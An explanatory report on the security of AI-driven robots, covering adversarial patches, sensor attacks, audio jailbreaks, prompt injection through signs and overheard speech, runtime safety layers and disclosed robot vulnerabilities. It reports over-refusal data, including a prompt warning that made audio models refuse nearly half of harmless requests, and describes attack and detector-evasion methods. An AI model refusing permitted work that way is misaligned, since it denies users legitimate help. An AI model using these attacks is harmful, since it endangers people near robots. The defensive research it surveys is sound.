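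The number of possible sounds, lasers and radio signals is unlimited, so the researchers built their test signals from features that earlier attacks had in common, such as frequency and strength. A sensor doesn't crash when a signal exposes a flaw, so they used distortions in its output as feedback, since different flaws distort it in different ways. The system sorts each response by pattern, keeps any signal that produces a new pattern, and varies that signal to look for more.

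The system identified 46 vulnerabilities, six of them previously undisclosed, in 13 sensors of nine types. Zheng and colleagues report that it found more vulnerabilities, and more kinds, than manual methods such as frequency sweeps did in the same time. Standard tests for electromagnetic interference don't replace it, because they use too narrow a range of signals. However, the search relies on patterns from past attacks, so it may miss a flaw that needs a very different signal. Someone also has to work out what each flaw would do in a complete robot and decide whether to fix it.

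### Training a model on attacks

No sensor defence will catch everything, and a printed sticker doesn't disturb the sensor at all. Adversarial training tries to make the model itself less sensitive. Written as a formula, it is a search within a search:

minimise over θ: average over examples (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in Δ of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, x for an input, y for the correct output and ℓ for the loss. Δ is the set of changes δ that the developer assumes the attacker can make. The inner search looks for the change that most increases the current model's loss, and the outer search adjusts θ to make that loss as small as possible.

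Suppose one version of a model has a loss of 0.1 on clean images and 5 under the worst attack, while another has losses of 0.3 and 0.8. Ordinary training favours the first version, while adversarial training favours the second, which performs slightly worse when nobody is attacking.

Everything depends on Δ. If it contains small stickers, the training gives the model no reason to resist a large poster, a laser or a spoken order. Protection may carry over when a new attack disturbs the model in a similar way, but nothing in the formula promises it. Even inside Δ, the developer can't usually find the true maximum and has to settle for the worst attack that a limited search turns up. (Lu and colleagues' training for VLAs, described earlier, drew its attacks at random instead of searching for the worst.)

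Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied the idea to the part of OpenVLA that turns images into internal numbers, called the visual encoder. Their attack, EDPA, is a printed patch that covers about 5% of the camera image and makes those numbers as wrong as possible. Their defence retrains a copy E of the original encoder E₀ so as to minimise

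½·|E(v) − E₀(v)|² + ½·|E(v with patch) − E₀(v)|²

where v is a clean image. The first half keeps the new encoder faithful to the old one on clean images. The second makes it produce, for an image with a patch, the numbers that the old encoder gave without it. The researchers restarted the patch from random noise every 1,000 training steps, so that the encoder wouldn't just learn to ignore one particular pattern.

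Yin and Zhang (2026) argue in *VLAGuard* that correct numbers for the whole image aren't enough, because a robot arm depends on a few details, such as the gap between gripper and cup. When the model chooses a movement, it gives each part of the image a weight, called attention. Their own patch draws attention away from those details. Their defence retrains the visual encoder so that attention on patched images matches the original model's attention on clean ones, both at each moment and in how it changes over time. Neither defence slows the robot down, because the extra computation all happens during training.

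The table gives the percentage of attempts OpenVLA failed in simulation after each kind of training. Before this training, both patches made the model fail every time on all four task suites.

| Suite | Xu and colleagues, no patch | Xu and colleagues, EDPA patch | Yin and Zhang, no patch | Yin and Zhang, their own patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 17.9 | 39.4 | 14.3 | 15.6 |
| Object | 17.3 | 58.6 | 11.7 | 12.8 |
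| Goal | 22.8 | 73.9 | 20.9 | 23.6 |
| Long | 49.0 | 91.2 | 46.3 | 51.4 |

Xu and colleagues' defence made a real difference on short tasks, but on average the robot still failed about two times in three. It also reduced failures under two older patch attacks, by 19 and 36 percentage points, so some of the protection extended beyond the patches used in training.

Yin and Zhang's results look far better, and they also tested their defence on a real arm. In 500 trials each with their patch in view, the undefended model succeeded 23.0% of the time and the defended model 67.4%. The defended model still failed in about a third of trials.

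Their comparison with the older defence needs some care, because several of the failure rates they list for it differ from those that Xu and colleagues published. They also list some of the published numbers under a different attack, perhaps through a copying error. For example, they give a failure rate of 99.8% for EDPA patches on the Object suite, while the original paper gives 58.6%.

### What a mathematical guarantee covers

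Defences that merely seem to work have a poor record. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) notes that researchers had already "broken" many of them, and offers a method that comes with a proof. Randomised smoothing takes an ordinary classifier f, adds random noise ε to the input many times, and chooses the answer that comes up most often:

g(x) = the answer c for which f(x + ε) = c is most probable

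The strength of the noise is σ. An attacker's small change gets lost in noise that is much larger, and the proof turns this intuition into a distance. If the most common answer has probability pA and the runner-up pB, then no change to the input smaller than R can alter the result, where

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. It gives 1.28 for 0.9 and −1.28 for 0.1. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is therefore 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. More noise doesn't always increase R, because it can also make inputs harder to classify. If doubling σ to 1 lowers pA to 0.7 and raises pB to 0.3, R falls to 0.52.

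A radius of 0.64 is small. It limits the total change to an image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1 in this example. If a total change of 0.64 is spread evenly, each value changes by 0.0016, which is less than half of one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital picture. A patch like the one in EDPA replaces 7,500 values. If it changes them by 0.3 on average, the total change is at least 26, about 40 times the radius.

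An injected sentence also falls outside the guarantee, because a new voice is a large change to a recording. A more basic problem is that the guarantee covers whether the answer stays the same, not whether the robot should act on it. If an intruder says "unlock the door" and the speech recogniser transcribes it correctly, smoothing makes that transcript more stable.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because the developer can only estimate pA and pB by running the model on many noisy copies of the same input. That is hard to fit in between the movements of an arm. The method was designed for a choice between labels, whereas an arm's movements are continuous, and a tiny change in one of them is usually harmless. *CertVLA* (2026) therefore uses a different method, which masks parts of the image and checks whether the resulting actions agree. When it certifies a decision, the action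 stays close to one calculated with the attack masked out. This guarantee covers patches and surface textures up to a set size, which are closer to what someone could put on a table. It still has to run the model several times for each decision, and it doesn't protect against spoken attacks.

### Guarding a model that listens

Audio language models have fewer defences of their own. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, May 2026) compared two defences on ten open models: VoiceShield, a separate filter that screens the audio before the model receives it, and a written warning in the model's standing instructions. The researchers used 100 harmful and 100 harmless spoken requests, and averaged the attack success rate over the plain harmful requests and five kinds of attack.

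| Defence | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield filter | 16.5% | 30.7% |
| Written warning | 6.4% | 46.1% |

The warning blocked the most attacks, but models given it refused nearly half of the harmless requests. These requests came from a benchmark for testing safeguards, so everyday requests would probably be refused less often. The filter led to fewer refusals but hardly helped against attackers who could keep trying different versions of the same speech.

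The filter took 0.136 seconds per request, which hardly matters for a chatbot that needs six seconds to answer. But the speech-driven VLA that Nan and colleagues built starts moving 0.109 seconds after an instruction, so a filter like this would more than double the delay. With the written warning, answers took 4.5 seconds instead of 6.3. This apparent gain means little, because the models wrote shorter answers and the 4.5 seconds is an average over the only two requests that all ten models still answered.

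The comparison also measures a different danger from the one a robot's owner mostly faces. The attackers were users who wanted harmful answers, whereas a bystander can use harmless words to ask a robot to open the back door.

### A hundred interruptions a day

A detector that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless speech can still produce mostly false alarms. A robot in a busy hospital lobby might hear 10,000 harmless utterances a day, as might 100 household robots hearing 100 each. The detector would then raise 100 false alarms a day. If it also caught one real attack, 100 of its 101 alarms would be false. Staff would learn to dismiss the alarms, probably including the real one. Reducing false alarms to one a day would require a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

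Two detectors can help if they rely on different evidence. If each independently flags 1% of legitimate speech by mistake, and the robot reacts only when both raise an alarm, the 100 interruptions fall to one. But if each independently catches 90% of attacks, the pair catches only 81%. Background noise will often cause both to make mistakes at once, so the reduction in interruptions is likely to be smaller.

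The problem is worse for cameras, because a robot checks many images for every order it hears. At five images a second, a 1% error rate gives three false alarms a minute.

The robot's response to an alarm matters at least as much as the alarm rate. Asking people to repeat a hundred orders would take a few minutes in total, but refusing a hundred orders would make the robot useless, as with the plan-checking judge in PROTEA. Refusing a single "stop" could injure somebody, so a detector for fake speech shouldn't be able to block that word, even when it rates the voice as almost certainly fake.

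### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence usually performs best in the paper that introduces it, which often tests it against older attacks. Xu and colleagues' training cut the failure rate under their own patches to about 66%, but Yin and Zhang measured a failure rate of 96.6% when they attacked it with a newer kind of patch. Chen and colleagues' detector for altered recordings caught about a quarter fewer of them once the attacker adapted.

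A fair test therefore gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence and time to work around it. Yin and Zhang did part of this by recalculating their patches with access to the retrained encoder, and failures rose only to 25.9%, from 23.3% with no patch. Either the defence is very good or the search for a better patch was too weak, because this training may be particularly effective against searches built around attention. Feng and colleagues didn't test attackers who could calculate a way around the defences, and didn't play any of the sounds through the air. A skilled attacker might therefore succeed more often than they reported, and an attacker playing sounds across a noisy room might succeed less often.

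In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) observed that patches which work across many tasks tend to confuse a VLA about where its own arm is. Their defence uses the arm's joint sensors, which measure its position independently of the camera, to calculate where the arm should appear in the image. It compares that with where the model's visual features place the arm, and masks the suspicious parts of the image if the two disagree. When a real arm had to put a toy duck in a bowl, the model succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and 5 of 20 with one. With the defence on, the defence detected the patch in all 20 attacked trials, and the model completed the task in 16 of them.

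The researchers then attacked their own defence in simulation, using some patches that left the arm's appearance alone and others that minimised the mismatch the detector measures. The better a patch evaded the detector, the less harm it did, until it was little more harmful than random noise. This is stronger evidence for the defence than a high detection rate against patches designed without knowledge of the detector, but it applies only to attacks that disturb how the model perceives the arm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a patch made for a specific task could instead change how the model perceives the object, and the joint sensors provide no information about the object.

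## Can a robot stay safe after its model has been fooled?

An attack that gets past the filters and detectors can make the robot's model output the action the attacker chose. People may still be safe if the robot has a runtime safety layer, which is software or hardware, separate from the AI model, that can block or limit the model's commands as the robot moves. Engineers can restrict who may order an action, check the plan, limit the movement, and give people a way to stop the robot.

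### Who may order what

The model may fail to keep the user's words apart from words on signs or the television, because it receives both as the same kind of input. The markers between them "do not create a hard security boundary", according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. SQL injection, in which attackers type database commands into web forms, does have one, because programmers can send the commands and the contents of the form separately.

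Three independent researchers have tried to prove that the separation can't be perfect. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider an ideal detector that looks at the model's internal numbers and guesses whether they came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally common, its error rate is

error = ½·(1 − TV)

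The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the numbers for trusted and untrusted text differ. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they have identical distributions. At 0.98, even the ideal detector is wrong 1% of the time. Single words are certain to overlap, because "stop" starts out as the same numbers whether it comes from the owner or a poster. But a model processes words in context, and the proof only assumes that the numbers still overlap in context. It is therefore better as an explanation of why separating the two kinds of text is hard than as evidence that no training could do it. The result also doesn't apply when something outside the model decides which actions to allow.

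David C recommends such outside controls and mentions a simple rule for them, which is that a model should have only a person's privileges while it processes that person's text. A robot that reads a visitor's note could then do only what the visitor is allowed to ask for. Taken literally, the rule would severely limit a robot, because it sees and hears things from strangers all day.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) applies the idea to each part of an order separately. Software turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions, objects, places, limits and times, which the user confirms with a digital signature. Each piece of information then carries a label for its source. Text in camera images and overheard speech may inform the planner but can't change a signed destination.

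In one example, a hospital robot has an order to take medicine to Station 101. On the way, it reads a notice that the station is closed and that deliveries should go to Station 103. The notice may be genuine, so the robot can stop and ask or accept a newly signed order, but it can't change the destination on its own.

In 240 trials, the researchers tried to make two language-model planners depart from a signed order. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 23 of its 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of its 120. The permission check rejected all 109 unauthorised actions, but these were fairly easy to catch, since a simple comparison can tell Station 101 from Station 103. The check also accepted all seven harmless actions the researchers tried, though that is too few to establish how often it would block legitimate work. They haven't tested it on a physical robot.

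In an early run, the check also let the robot return to base when it shouldn't have. The order was supposed to allow this only when the battery was low, but nobody had written that condition down. A signature proves who approved an order but can't show whether the order is complete. Once the researchers added the condition, the check rejected the same action.

Permission to move can also become invalid before the robot moves, for instance if someone walks into the area. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026) therefore proposes tying each permission for an excavator to one exact motion and rechecking it periodically during that motion.

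Chepuri and Srivastava's system can demand extra approvals for risky actions. In a home, the robot might wait for a tap on the owner's phone before it unlocks a door. A spoken "yes" would be less secure, because the attacker could probably inject that too. Approval requests also need to be rare, or the owner will start approving them without reading. The researchers suggest authorising emergency actions, such as stopping, in advance so that they need no fresh approval.

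### Checking the plan against the room

A robot can have permission for an action that is dangerous at that moment. For example, its owner may send it down a corridor without knowing that somebody is lying on the floor. PROTEA, described earlier, has a language model judge each step of the plan. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which uses a language model to write constraints and ordinary software to enforce them.

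The robot's designer begins with general rules, which in the experiments were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically, and to avoid potentially hazardous areas. As the robot moves, it builds a map of places and objects, with links showing which places it can reach from each location. A separate language model, the "root of trust", receives the rules, a description of what the robot can do, and the current map. It never receives the user's request, so a manipulated request can't make it disregard the rules.

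This model works through the rules and writes constraints for the current scene in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. If the map shows a person in region 2, the rule against harm might become

□ ¬goto(region_2)

which means "at no time drive to region 2". The constraints are joined so that all of them must hold:

φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

Ordinary software then translates the planner's steps into the same notation and checks them in order. If the plan satisfies φ_safe, the robot carries it out. If it doesn't, the software substitutes behaviour that does.

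The researchers tested RoboGuard on a planner based on GPT-4o, using requests for seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into a person. They worded each request ten ways and tried each wording in three kinds of simulated environment, for 210 trials per attack. They then repeated part of the test on a wheeled Jackal robot, using 35 harmful requests.

| Test | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
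|---|---|---|
| Simulation: safe tasks carried out | 100% | 100% |
| Simulation: plain harmful requests carried out | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Simulation: harmful requests under the strongest prepared attack | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Simulation: harmful requests when the attacker also knows RoboGuard's internal state | not tested | 5.2% |
| Real robot: safe tasks carried out | 100% | 100% |
| Real robot: harmful requests under attack | 100% | 0% |

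In one trial, the real robot was ordered to find a person and collide with them. The map showed no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard added a new constraint and prevented the collision.

The drop from 92.3% to 2.3% is large, but the 5.2% figure is more useful because that attacker could adapt to the defence. Zero successes in 35 trials is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%. The perfect score on safe tasks comes from only ten tasks, which involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas. RoboGuard might well interfere more with a kitchen robot, which handles knives and hot pans.

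Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the software always enforces the constraints it receives. The remaining failures came from missing or wrong constraints, for example when the language model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When the language model did not write out its reasoning first, the attack success rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

All these attackers were users who ordered something harmful. Somebody who tampers with the surroundings could instead attack through the map, which is built from the robot's sensor data. If a blurred camera misses a person, RoboGuard would have no basis for writing a constraint about them. And if the mapping software copied the words on a sign into an object's name, the attacker's text would reach the model that is supposed to be shielded from it. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised map would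 cause safety failures.

RoboGuard and the permission check also catch different mistakes. RoboGuard would probably let a robot deliver medicine to the wrong room, since the trip is harmless. Neither safeguard controls the robot's speed.

### A simple controller that takes over

Engineers have long had to run controllers they couldn't fully trust. One approach is the Simplex architecture, which began as a way to test new controllers safely on critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A complex controller, which in a robot could be a VLA, normally runs the machine. If the situation becomes dangerous, a monitor switches control to a much simpler controller, which often just stops the machine. In the version in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor can return control to the complex controller once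 the robot is safe and stable.

With this arrangement, the proof only has to cover the monitor and the simple controller, not the VLA. Engineers can keep both small enough to analyse. But the monitor must act while the simple controller can still prevent the accident, so it has to allow for the robot's stopping distance. At speed v and deceleration a, this is the braking distance v²/(2a) given earlier, plus the distance v·t that the robot covers in the delay t before the brakes act.

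A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds before it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, needs 0.86 metres to stop. It travels 0.30 metres before the brakes act and 0.56 metres after. At half the speed it needs only 0.29 metres, about a third as much, and if it hits somebody at that speed, it has a quarter of the kinetic energy.

A speed limit in the motor controller is one of the cheapest protections, and it works the same way whatever the model outputs. A force limit is similar. The robot can estimate how hard it is pushing from its motors or joint sensors, without a camera, and give way above a set value. But the right value depends on what the robot is holding. A push of 20 newtons from a flat hand, spread over 10 square centimetres, is hardly noticeable. The same push through a knife tip of one square millimetre produces a thousand times the pressure.

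### Slowing down near people

A fixed speed limit low enough for a crowded kitchen would make the robot needlessly slow in an empty one. A control barrier function lets the limit depend on the situation. The engineer chooses a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger, for example

h(x) = distance to the nearest person − 0.5 metres

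The aim is to keep h(x) ≥ 0 at all times. To do this, a filter allows only movements for which

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the engineer sets. With α = 1 per second, a robot that has one metre to spare may approach at up to 1 metre a second. With 20 centimetres to spare it may approach at 20 centimetres a second, and with nothing to spare it may not come any closer. The condition implies that

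h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt)

and the right-hand side never falls below zero if h starts at zero or above. A robot that starts out safe therefore stays safe, provided that it can always find a movement that meets the condition.

The filter changes the model's command as little as possible. If the model outputs u_model, the filter sends the motors the command u that solves

minimise |u − u_model|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h

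The filter leaves u_model unchanged when it already meets the condition, which is why *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) calls such filters fast and minimally invasive. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) adapts the method to VLAs that output several movements at once by filtering each batch as a whole. In its demonstration on a real robot, the filter steered the arm around a bottle, and the arm still completed its task.

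The guarantee fails if the motors can't deliver the braking that the filter requires. A robot that approaches as fast as the rule allows has to brake at α²·h. With α = 1 and one metre to spare, this is 1 metre per second squared, which the robot in the stopping example could manage. With α = 3 it would be 9, more than four times what that robot's brakes can deliver. The guarantee can also fail when somebody walks towards a robot that has its back to the wall, because h shrinks even though the robot is standing still, and no command can prevent it.

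Checking distances also misses some dangers, such as the earlier example of bleach in a drinking glass. Some filters add rules based on what objects are. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a design in which a fast filter prevents collisions while slower language models, running about once a second, monitor the scene and translate instructions into formal rules. Such a rule could keep cleaning products away from cups. But the robot would have to recognise the bleach, and altered camera images like those in RoboSpoof could prevent it from doing so.

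### When the safety layer receives the same false reading

The filter can only use the distance the sensors report. Suppose a person is half a metre away, exactly at the limit, but a false reading puts them a metre further away. The filter calculates h = 1 instead of h = 0, so it lets the robot approach at 1 metre a second, and the log will record no violation of the rule.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) states that a formal guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true, such as those about the robot's state and how it moves. Chepuri and Srivastava's proofs assume that the software estimating the robot's state is trustworthy, and RoboGuard needs an accurate map. A single corrupted camera could therefore undermine the permission check, the plan check and the motion limit together, even though they appear to be separate layers.

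The obvious remedy is to give the safety layer its own sensor. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that using different algorithms or kinds of sensor reduces the failures that two systems share. If a VLA relies on cameras, its monitor could use a laser scanner and contact strips on the arm. An attacker can fool a laser scanner too, but would have to fool the cameras at the same time and keep the two sets of readings consistent.

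Control theorists have worked out when a robot could stay safe without any sensor known to be trustworthy. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) derives conditions that guarantee safety against every possible attack on the sensors. Roughly, the readings that the attacker hasn't tampered with must still contain enough information about the system. Identifying those readings can take too much computation for a moving machine. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, avoid most of that computation by using past readings and commands to calculate an action that satisfies a cautious version of the barrier condition. They tested this only in numerical examples. Both results apply to linear systems, whose response is proportional to their input, and a walking humanoid is not a linear system.

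### Stopping a machine that needs power to stand

An emergency stop relies on a person who can see the danger directly. It should be a physical button whose circuit bypasses the AI model, so that it still works when an altered sound has kept the robot from hearing "stop".

Stopping an industrial arm is fairly simple. Hyundai Robotics' *Emergency stop* manual page describes how the system cuts power to the motors and applies the brakes. People can easily reach the switches from outside the danger area, but a walking robot's danger area moves with it. According to Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, users of a legged robot should assume that it needs up to about a metre to stop on flat ground, and possibly more on slopes. Its stop button is on its rear, where somebody in front of it can't easily reach, although it also has a remote stop. If a person takes a second to press the button,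 a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second travels 1.5 metres in that time, in addition to the 0.86 metres in the earlier example.

Cutting the power can make a humanoid fall, and Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the shutdown. The article comes from a company that sells safety technology, but the physics supports the warning. When a rigid 1.7-metre pole topples, its tip hits the ground at about 7 metres a second. A limp humanoid would fold up and probably land more slowly, but it could weigh as much as an adult.

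The alternative is a controlled stop, in which the robot kneels or sits down before losing power. The balance controller keeps running for another second or two during this stop, and it still relies on data from the motion sensors. If the robot is moving dangerously because sound is shaking its gyroscope, the controlled stop may fail for the same reason, and letting the robot fall may be less dangerous. Designers would have to decide beforehand which kind of stop to use for each kind of fault.

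An attacker can also exploit a stop that is easy to trigger. Chepuri and Srivastava point out that false warnings can keep a robot standing still without making it do anything unsafe. If the robot is a humanoid that collapses when it stops, a false alarm could cause a fall as well as a delay.

### What the standards require

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots, and its 2025 revision covers several of these layers. ANSI, the American standards body, lists clearer requirements for functional safety among the changes, meaning the reliability of protective functions such as the emergency stop. The revision also sorts robots into two classes, sets out how to measure the maximum force of Class I robots, and requires cybersecurity "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". The cybersecurity requirement plainly covers someone who breaks into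 the controller, but it is less clear whether it covers someone who holds up a sign to fool the robot's model.

According to The Robot Report, the revision includes the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, the specification for robots that work beside people. IDEC, a maker of safety switches, lists a clause on a single point of control, which normally means that nobody can start the robot from elsewhere while someone is controlling it from nearby. This permission rule is meant for control panels, and it isn't obvious how to apply it to a robot that takes orders from any voice in the room. The revision also introduces a "normal stop", which IBF Solutions, a consultancy, says should stop the robot safely, for instance without dropping its load, and so reduce misuse of the emergency stop.

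The part of the standard that covers the robot itself applies only to industrial environments (ISO, 2025). It excludes household products, healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public, so it doesn't cover a humanoid that makes breakfast in a home.

The humanoid study group of IEEE (2025), an engineers' association, found another gap in most robot standards, which are written for machines that are fixed in place or stay upright without actively balancing. According to the proposal for a new standard published by the British body BSI, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, doesn't address factories.

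The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant for robots that need active control to keep their balance and, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026 it was still a committee draft. Novanta, a company involved in the work, says the work began in July 2025 and follows a three-year timeline, which would put the finished text in mid-2028. The standard will apply only to workplaces closed to the public. For robots in homes, the draft refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482.

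## How likely are such attacks outside the laboratory?

In at least one case, a hacker remotely took over strangers' Ecovacs robot vacuums and used them to abuse people with obscenities and racial slurs. *Hacking Embodied AI*, an overview by the threat intelligence vendor Recorded Future, mentions this incident as an early sign of what may follow. Its examples of attacks by voice and by written sign are all researchers' demonstrations, including DARKNAVY's takeover of a humanoid in Shanghai. It names no confirmed case of malicious use of a sound, a light signal, a spoken injection or a sign against a robot.

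Larger counts don't show how common attacks are, because they also include flaws that nobody is known to have used. VicOne, which sells security for cars and robots, has tracked more than 20 "incidents and vulnerability disclosures" over 18 months but doesn't say how many were attacks. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry, *Critical Vulnerability in Hugging Face LeRobot AI Platform Enables Remote Code Execution* (2026), on what an attacker could do with a flaw in robot software that had no patch at the time.

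### Why missing cases are weak evidence

Recorded Future's overview can't rule out that sensor attacks have already happened, and such attacks are easy to miss. If a robot falls over because of a sound nobody can hear, its owner will probably suspect a faulty part. If the robot obeys a fake voice command, its log may show an ordinary order.

If people recognised and publicised only one in 50 sensor attacks, there would be a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that the public had heard of none of the first 20. The one-in-50 figure is invented, but the true share could easily be that low because few owners know what to look for. In its CTFtime profile, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, writes that security researchers have "only begun to explore" how robots can be hacked.

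The lack of known cases is better evidence against frequent, dramatic attacks than against rare or quiet ones. If strangers regularly made robots run at people in shopping centres, somebody would have filmed it. The lack of cases is also weak evidence about future attacks, because few robots so far take spoken orders around strangers.

### Break-ins that researchers have demonstrated

Ordinary security flaws in robots are much better documented. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, an attack on Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of the robot's computer. An infected robot could then find and infect other Unitree robots in range. The published demonstration only restarted a robot,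 but Makris was concerned that police in Nottinghamshire had begun testing a Go2, a vulnerable model. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed "the majority of the fixes" and would release them soon.

UniBLEed, which Olivier Laflamme published on 27 August 2026, also gave an attacker in Bluetooth range full control, this time of the computer that moves the G1 EDU, a version of the G1 humanoid. A second, separate flaw let an attacker in from a nearby network. The Bluetooth attack worked because Unitree's cloud service lacked an ownership check, and the company added one in July. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that this stops the attack as Laflamme demonstrated it. An attacker would now need an account linked to the target robot, or a key obtained some other way.

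In August, The Hacker News could not confirm that a fixed version of the robot's own software existed. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that Unitree released one on 1 September, though Laflamme hasn't checked that it works. He tested robot-to-robot infection on only two G1s in one room, so its spread through a whole warehouse is still an extrapolation.

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), an advisory from Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, describes a critical flaw that let an attacker impersonate the operator's tablet and take full control of the robot. The robot accepts remote connections over Wi-Fi and the mobile phone network, so the attacker might not have to be nearby.

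The second advisory, which has the same title, covers a later version of the control app. INCIBE (2026) warns that anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch through its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop without logging in. Another flaw let an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control. INCIBE knew of no fix for any of the six flaws when it published the two advisories, and it listed none as exploited.

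### What the robot flaw database counts

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community launched an open database of disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they use. VicOne helped build it. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that, of 1,134 records the group assessed, 897 (79.1%) describe flaws that an attacker can use over a network or from nearby, for example by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only eight require someone to touch the hardware. Most of the remaining 229 presumably require the attacker to have some access to the software already.

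Of these records, 255 are specific to robots, and 167 of those describe flaws that can be exploited without a login or any action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255, or 49.8%, compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the other 128 may have a fix that nobody has documented. The group also judged that 81 could seriously affect people's physical safety, but that doesn't mean anyone was hurt.

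None of these figures measures the risk from sound. The database covers disclosed software flaws, and "nearby" means within reach of a radio or local network, not within earshot. Ultrasound can affect every robot with a certain microphone even if nobody has filed a record of it. We therefore can't infer from the 79.1% that four out of five future attacks will come over a network.

The records also depend on which robots researchers can get. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. More expensive robots may have fewer known flaws simply because few outsiders have tested them.

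Even for software, attackers use only a small fraction of known flaws. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI's help in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is about the usual rate. At that rate, we would expect attacks on about three of the 255 robot flaws, but the rate may not hold for robots because it comes from software in general, where website systems receive a third of the attacks.

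When a severe flaw in the software of Universal Robots' industrial arms was disclosed, the American cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks using it, according to TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot*. Universal Robots had released a patch, but owners still had to install it. They may have little time to do so, because Joos reports that half of first confirmed attacks now come within 80 days of disclosure, down from 120 days a year earlier.

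### Why wireless and cloud flaws might come first

The strongest reason to start with wireless and cloud flaws is that a single attacker can use them to reach many robots. In February 2026, an engineer named Sammy Azdoufal was trying to steer a DJI vacuum cleaner with a game controller. According to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*, he accidentally gained access to about 6,700 vacuum cleaners around the world, along with their floor plans and live video. He reported the problem, and DJI released updates, although some security concerns remained.

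Another researcher found that the credentials from one Shark vacuum cleaner could be used to command others in the same cloud region. He tested this on two machines he had bought. Over 24 hours he also saw about 674,000 serial numbers that gave a response linked to the command feature, but he did not take over those machines. Shark's manufacturer fixed the fault on its own servers in July, so owners didn't have to install anything, whereas few defences against sound could protect that many homes at once.

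A software attack is also easier to repeat than one that uses crafted sound, which an attacker may have to adapt to each microphone, speech recogniser and room. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, writes that Laflamme spent about three months on the G1. But once somebody has turned such work into a program, other people can often use it with little skill until the manufacturer fixes the flaw.

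An attacker close enough to play a sound to a robot may also be close enough to reach it by Bluetooth. If a Bluetooth flaw gives them full control, they have little reason to use sound instead. They could watch through the robot's cameras and regain access later, whereas a false voice command usually produces a single action.

Manufacturers have had plenty of warning about such flaws. IOActive (2026), a security company, recalls examining robots from several makers, including Universal Robots, in 2017 and finding nearly 50 flaws. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) expects attackers to target passwords and other credentials, cloud services and update channels. Recorded Future, which has a commercial interest in such warnings, considers a major incident involving embodied AI "almost certain" within a decade. Its possible scenarios, such as industrial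 espionage or a hijacked robot injuring someone, don't require any trick with sound.

### Why the sensors can't wait

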